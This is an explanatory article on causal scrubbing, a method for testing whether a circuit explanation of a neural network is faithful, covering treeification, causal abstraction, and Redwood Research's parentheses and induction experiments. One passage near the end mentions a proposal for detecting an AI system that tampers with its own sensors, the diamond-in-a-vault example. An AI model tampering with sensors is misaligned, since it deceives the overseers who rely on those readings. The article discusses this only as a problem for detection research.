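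Brunello and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the model must work out who received something. If John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives away some milk, the model should answer "John". In GPT-2 small, the search found 97.5% of the nodes in the accepted explanation but only 47.6% of its edges. On a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's (lower is better), the method scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small and tied with the best alternative. For Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.72 for choosing edges at random and 0.01 for the best alternative. They suspect that their search found too few edges because the extra layers add so many paths. The benchmark accepts only scores for edges, so they had to add up the scores of all the paths through each edge, which meant the benchmark didn't test whether the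 paths themselves were right.

Researchers could also run causal scrubbing on a small random part of the tree each time. This would avoid the exponential amount of computation, but it is unclear whether the test would remain as strict.

A tester could also check each step of the explanation separately. This requires learning a map from the activations of each important node to the values of the matching node in the interpretation. The tester then computes the next value twice, once by translating the activations and then applying the interpretation's rule, and once by applying the network's function and then translating the result. The two answers should agree. The time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the graphs, although learning the maps takes extra work. However, an error in one step never reaches the next, so an explanation can pass even if its small errors would add up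 to a large one.

### What researchers do in practice

Most published tests of circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour) avoid the full tree. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies. Three ablated only nodes, one ablated edges and two ablated paths. The seventh used paths to find its circuit but nodes to evaluate it. Miller and colleagues describe branch ablation as part of a rigorous evaluation but left it out of their own experiments because it is often intractable.

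Computing time only partly explains why few researchers have built on causal scrubbing. In his retrospective comment under Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris doesn't mention it and gives three other reasons. The method is "moderately annoying" to implement. It also makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve, so researchers have little incentive to use it. Finally, he says that the field doesn't focus much on checking whether explanations are faithful, and that his team failed to persuade many people that a low score reveals a serious fault. The results did persuade Redwood, which stopped working on interpretability a few months later.

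Someone replying to Shlegeris pointed out that researchers have had some success with the method on very small models. This person had written a version by hand to test explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic, and found that the explanations held up well. Redwood released its software, but a team member advised newcomers to write their own because the existing code was probably more trouble than it was worth. One reader wrote a limited version over a weekend.

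In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), the tree was probably not the main obstacle. The researchers trained transformers in which most weights were zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple Python tasks. The circuit that chooses the right quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, so its tree would be small.

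To check each circuit, the researchers fixed every node outside it at its average activation and confirmed that the model could still do the task. They also removed the circuit and confirmed that performance collapsed. Causal scrubbing would also have required activations with the same claimed meaning to be interchangeable, which held for some tasks but not others. The model would also have had to perform well when irrelevant nodes took any activation they normally produce, not just their average.

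The researchers had another reason to prefer averages to swaps between paired prompts. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name. Swapping activations between them left the name unchanged, so the test missed the part of the circuit that copies it. This objection applies to closely matched pairs, but causal scrubbing can draw its replacements from the whole dataset. The paper concludes that full confidence in the circuits will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

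In a large graph, a search that can fix thousands of nodes at their averages may find a set whose errors happen to cancel, so that a small circuit seems to explain everything. Some researchers now ablate random subsets of the discarded nodes, or use an optimiser to find the subset that does the most damage. This makes the test harder to pass, and it needs no tree because each trial is an ordinary run of the network.

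In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still name causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. The other is interchange interventions, which can use the network's ordinary graph. The survey's recommended methods for testing causal validity include interchange interventions and several kinds of ablation, but not causal scrubbing.

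## Does the tree make the test better?

Treeification lets a tester mix data in ways that the network's ordinary graph does not allow, and people who know causal scrubbing well disagree about what this achieves. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, concluded that only the tree makes causal scrubbing stricter than the other tests they examined. Jenny Nitishinskaya, who helped create causal scrubbing, replied in the comments that the tree makes hypotheses more expressive and doesn't really make the test stricter. For example, the tree lets a researcher express the hypothesis that one first-layer head matters to a single head in the second layer and to nothing else.

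The two sides compare different things. For a fixed hypothesis, the tree adds mixtures of data, which gives the hypothesis more ways to fail. If the researcher can also change the hypothesis, the tree lets them make claims about single paths. Such a claim may be true where the nearest claim about whole nodes is false, so a good explanation is more likely to pass.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

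The test in *Causal Abstraction* usually works on the ordinary graph. The tester swaps activations in the network, makes the matching swaps in the interpretation, and counts how often the two outputs agree. Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose swaps that should change nothing, and never intervenes on the interpretation itself.

This makes causal scrubbing more lenient in a way the tree cannot fix. Suppose a network adds two numbers, with node P passing on the first and node Q the second. Under a false hypothesis, P and Q each hold both numbers, and the output adds the first number from Q to the second number from P. Causal scrubbing then allows swaps at P and Q only between identical inputs, so the hypothesis scores 100%. The other test might run the network on (1, 2) with P's activation taken from (5, 7). The hypothesis predicts 1 + 7 = 8, but the network outputs 5 + 2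 = 7, so the hypothesis fails. Nitishinskaya says that this restriction on swaps isn't fundamental to causal scrubbing, and that nobody had yet written up a version without it.

Some of causal scrubbing's strictness also comes from making many swaps at once, which doesn't require a tree. Jenner and colleagues describe a network in which five nodes each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the output is the majority answer. Under a false interpretation, two nodes check only the lower limit, two check only the upper limit and one checks both. Swapping one node at a time never exposes the mistake, because the other four outvote it, but swapping all five at once does. If the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally likely, the network normally answers "yes" in 1/3 of runs, but the scrubbed network does so in only 11/48. Each of the five nodes feeds only the output, so simultaneous swaps on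 the ordinary graph give the same result as the tree.

### A hypothesis that only the tree rejects

The tree makes a difference when several nodes use the output of an intermediate node. This constructed example uses the four-node graph from earlier, in which B uses the input A, C uses A and B, and D uses B and C. The input consists of a bit s, which is also the right answer, and a value n that is irrelevant to the answer.

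- B copies s and n.
- C stores s, the n it receives from B and the n it receives from the input.
- D therefore sees three nuisance values, one from B and two from C. It outputs s unless all three differ, in which case it outputs the opposite bit.

A normal run has only one n, so D always outputs s. According to the hypothesis, B, C and D each represent s.

Swaps on the ordinary graph never contradict this. If the tester replaces only B's activation, C receives the new n from B and the old n from the input, so D receives two different values. If the tester replaces C's activation with one from an untouched run, both of C's nuisance values come from the same input, so D still receives at most two different values, whatever happens at B.

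In the tree, the three copies of the input agree on s but have independent nuisance values. With k equally likely values, the second copy's value differs from the first's with probability (k−1)/k, and the third's then differs from both with probability (k−2)/k. D is therefore wrong in (k−1)(k−2)/k² of runs. The last column of this table uses the share of wrong answers as the loss, which makes the shuffled loss 1/2.

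| Nuisance values (k) | Runs in which D is wrong | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 2/9, or 22% | 56% |
| 5 | 48% | 4% |
| 10 | 72% | −44% |

The full definition of causal abstraction would reject the hypothesis without needing a tree, because it covers every setting of the nodes, including one that gives C two mismatched values directly. But researchers rarely check the full definition. The usual test, with ordinary interchange interventions, would accept the hypothesis. Recursive interchange interventions would reject it, because they reproduce the tree's mixtures.

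### Is the rejection a discovery or an artefact?

One of causal scrubbing's creators defended this kind of rejection in a comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a study of where the method goes wrong. They argued that causal scrubbing derives an aggressive prediction from the hypothesis, and that if this prediction is false, something is wrong with the hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis implies that D will output s whatever the nuisance values are. It leaves out the fact that D compares those values.

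However, no input can trigger the comparison. B and C get n from the same place, so D never receives three different values in an ordinary run, even on inputs from outside the dataset. A researcher who only wanted to predict the network's answers would lose nothing by accepting the hypothesis. Jenner similarly writes that if we care only about behaviour on actual inputs, it isn't obvious that a second copy of a mechanism counts as important.

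I would call the rejection a discovery about the mechanism, but not about the behaviour.

A tester can't tell from the score whether any real input could produce the bad state. In another network, rare inputs might make the three values differ, and the same failure would then be a useful warning.

The researcher can also repair the hypothesis by saying that B represents both s and n. The copy of B that feeds C must then match C's datum on n, so D receives at most two different values and the hypothesis passes. The revised hypothesis is more complex, but it includes the agreement between nodes that D depends on.

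### Separate data can flatter a hypothesis

The tree permits more mixtures, but the score can still go up because it is an average over the mixtures drawn. In an example from Redwood Research, a network outputs the right answer plus noise with variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. Splitting the noise into two equal halves changes nothing in a normal run. But if each half comes from a different input, the total variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2, so the scrubbed network has half the loss of the real one and the hypothesis scores above 100%.

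By default, a node's unimportant parents share a datum, which prevents this when both halves are among them. This rule doesn't help if the researcher marks each half as important, because important parents get separate data.

Redwood Research's experiment with parentheses had a similar result. One head receives a sum of several terms at each position in the string. The hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss when the whole sum came from one string, 81% when the terms came from two strings, and 84% when they came from four. The score rose even though each change made the hypothesis more specific, which should have made the test harder. Some strings carried traces of evidence that they were unbalanced, and mixing terms from different strings diluted those traces. The researchers did not consider the higher scores legitimate.

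Separate data can also make a sound hypothesis look bad, as in the earlier example of three averaged copies of one function.

To counter inflated scores, Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis, such as a requirement that certain terms share a datum. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the adversary's version permit it. In the parentheses experiment, this would bring the 84% back down to 77%. However, the adversary may want to rewrite the network as a graph whose shape is incompatible with the original, and Redwood Research knew of no way to combine the two. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies formal explanations of neural networks, had worked on much the same problem without solving it.

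Averaging over runs can hide errors too. Scheurer and colleagues built a network that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is either −1 or 1. The hypothesis that this number doesn't matter is false, but resampling the number leaves the error at 2 in half the runs, raises it to 4 in a quarter and lowers it to 0 in the other quarter. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%. Comparing losses run by run would reveal the mistake, with or without a tree. Redwood Research prefers averages because a run-by-run comparison would require the explanation to account for random noise.

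### Who decides how to draw the graph?

Nitishinskaya sees treeification as mostly another rewrite of the network, with extra inputs added. On this view, the usual division into heads and layers has no special status, and researchers should draw whatever graph suits their hypothesis. Someone replied that if any rewrite is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. Nitishinskaya answered that the graph is a tool for finding causal relationships and breaking a problem into smaller pieces, and that we don't care about it for its own sake.

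That answer works for predicting behaviour, but it is less satisfying if the aim is to learn which algorithm the network runs, because causal scrubbing doesn't test how a node computes its output. Scheurer and colleagues tested a network that compares 1/x₀ with 1/x₁. A hypothesis that it simply compares x₀ with x₁ passed perfectly, since the two comparisons always give the same answer on positive numbers.

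Nitishinskaya also accepts that some applications should restrict rewrites, including treeification. One such application is a proposal for detecting when an AI system has tampered with its sensors, often explained with the example of a diamond in a vault. Several sensors report on the diamond, and the detector might use the fact that they all depend on the same diamond. Treeification would give each sensor its own copy of the diamond, and the copies could differ.

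### Results on parentheses and induction

Redwood Research's parentheses network has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads strings of up to 40 parentheses and almost never makes a mistake. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. A third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.

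| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads make the checks, ignoring how the string starts | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, including how the string starts | 0.30 | 93% |
| Also describes the inputs to the two counting heads | 0.55 | 88% |
| Describes the inputs to the depth head instead | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate measure of depth | 0.68 | 84% |
| Describes the inputs to all three heads | 1.22 | 72% |

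The first two hypotheses don't need a tree. Everything that feeds the final layer comes from an ordinary run on some string, so simultaneous swaps would give the same results. The tree first matters in the third row, where a first-layer head has to process one string for one counting head and a different string for the other. The score drops from 93% to 88% there, but the hypothesis also becomes more detailed, so we can't attribute the drop to the tree.

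The depth head shows how small errors compound. It checks for a failure at any position, and the test draws the input at each position separately. For example, if each of 40 positions had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 55% of balanced strings would produce at least one. Errors can also grow from layer to layer in any test that follows a change through to the output. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and an explanation that uses 32-bit numbers instead. Over a long simulation, the explanation would score as completely wrong under causal scrubbing, while testing each step separately would show only a small rounding error.

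The induction experiment used the tree differently. According to *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (2022), each run combined only two passages of text, the reference passage and one other. The tree let the researchers choose which passage went down each path, which fits Nitishinskaya's description better than Jenner's.

The researchers scored the values, queries and keys of the induction heads separately, then all together:

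| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation of induction | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Adds the first layer's average attention to the relevant token | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads intact | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces some of those heads with a simpler description | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
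| Adds exceptions for punctuation and a few common words | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard explanation, the product is 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 = 0.36, and the measured combined score was 35%. If the same pattern held for a hypothesis with twenty parts, each scoring 97%, the combined score would be 54%.

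None of these experiments ran the same hypothesis with and without the tree. Scheurer and colleagues didn't make this comparison either when they tested causal scrubbing on a network whose workings they knew. The network added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried all 24 hypotheses about that order. The loss rose as the hypotheses became more wrong, which is encouraging, but only the input fed more than one node, so the tree copied only the input. We therefore still don't know how much the tree changes scores on a trained network.

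### What does a score of 72% mean?

The two sets of percentages use different scales. For parentheses, 0% is the loss with shuffled labels (4.30). For induction, 0% is the loss when the induction heads process an unrelated passage (0.213). The untouched model's loss was 0.160, so the induction scale covers a difference of 0.053.

Even on a single scale, the numbers are hard to interpret. About 26% of the strings in the parentheses dataset are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, which counts as 87% of the loss recovered. The full hypothesis recovered only 72%. Its accuracy was better, at 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high partly because the network gives very confident answers, and each wrong one adds a lot.

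Comparisons between hypotheses are more informative. The hypothesis about the inputs to the counting heads, which includes a claim about a particular first-layer head, recovered 88%. When the researchers gave that head a random string, the score was still 84%, so the evidence for the claim is the difference of four points.

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote in a comment under Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret these scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. A score of 95% would have inclined him to think an explanation was basically right, but with the scores they had, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were useful or too incomplete to be worth anything. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such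 as finding inputs that fool the network.
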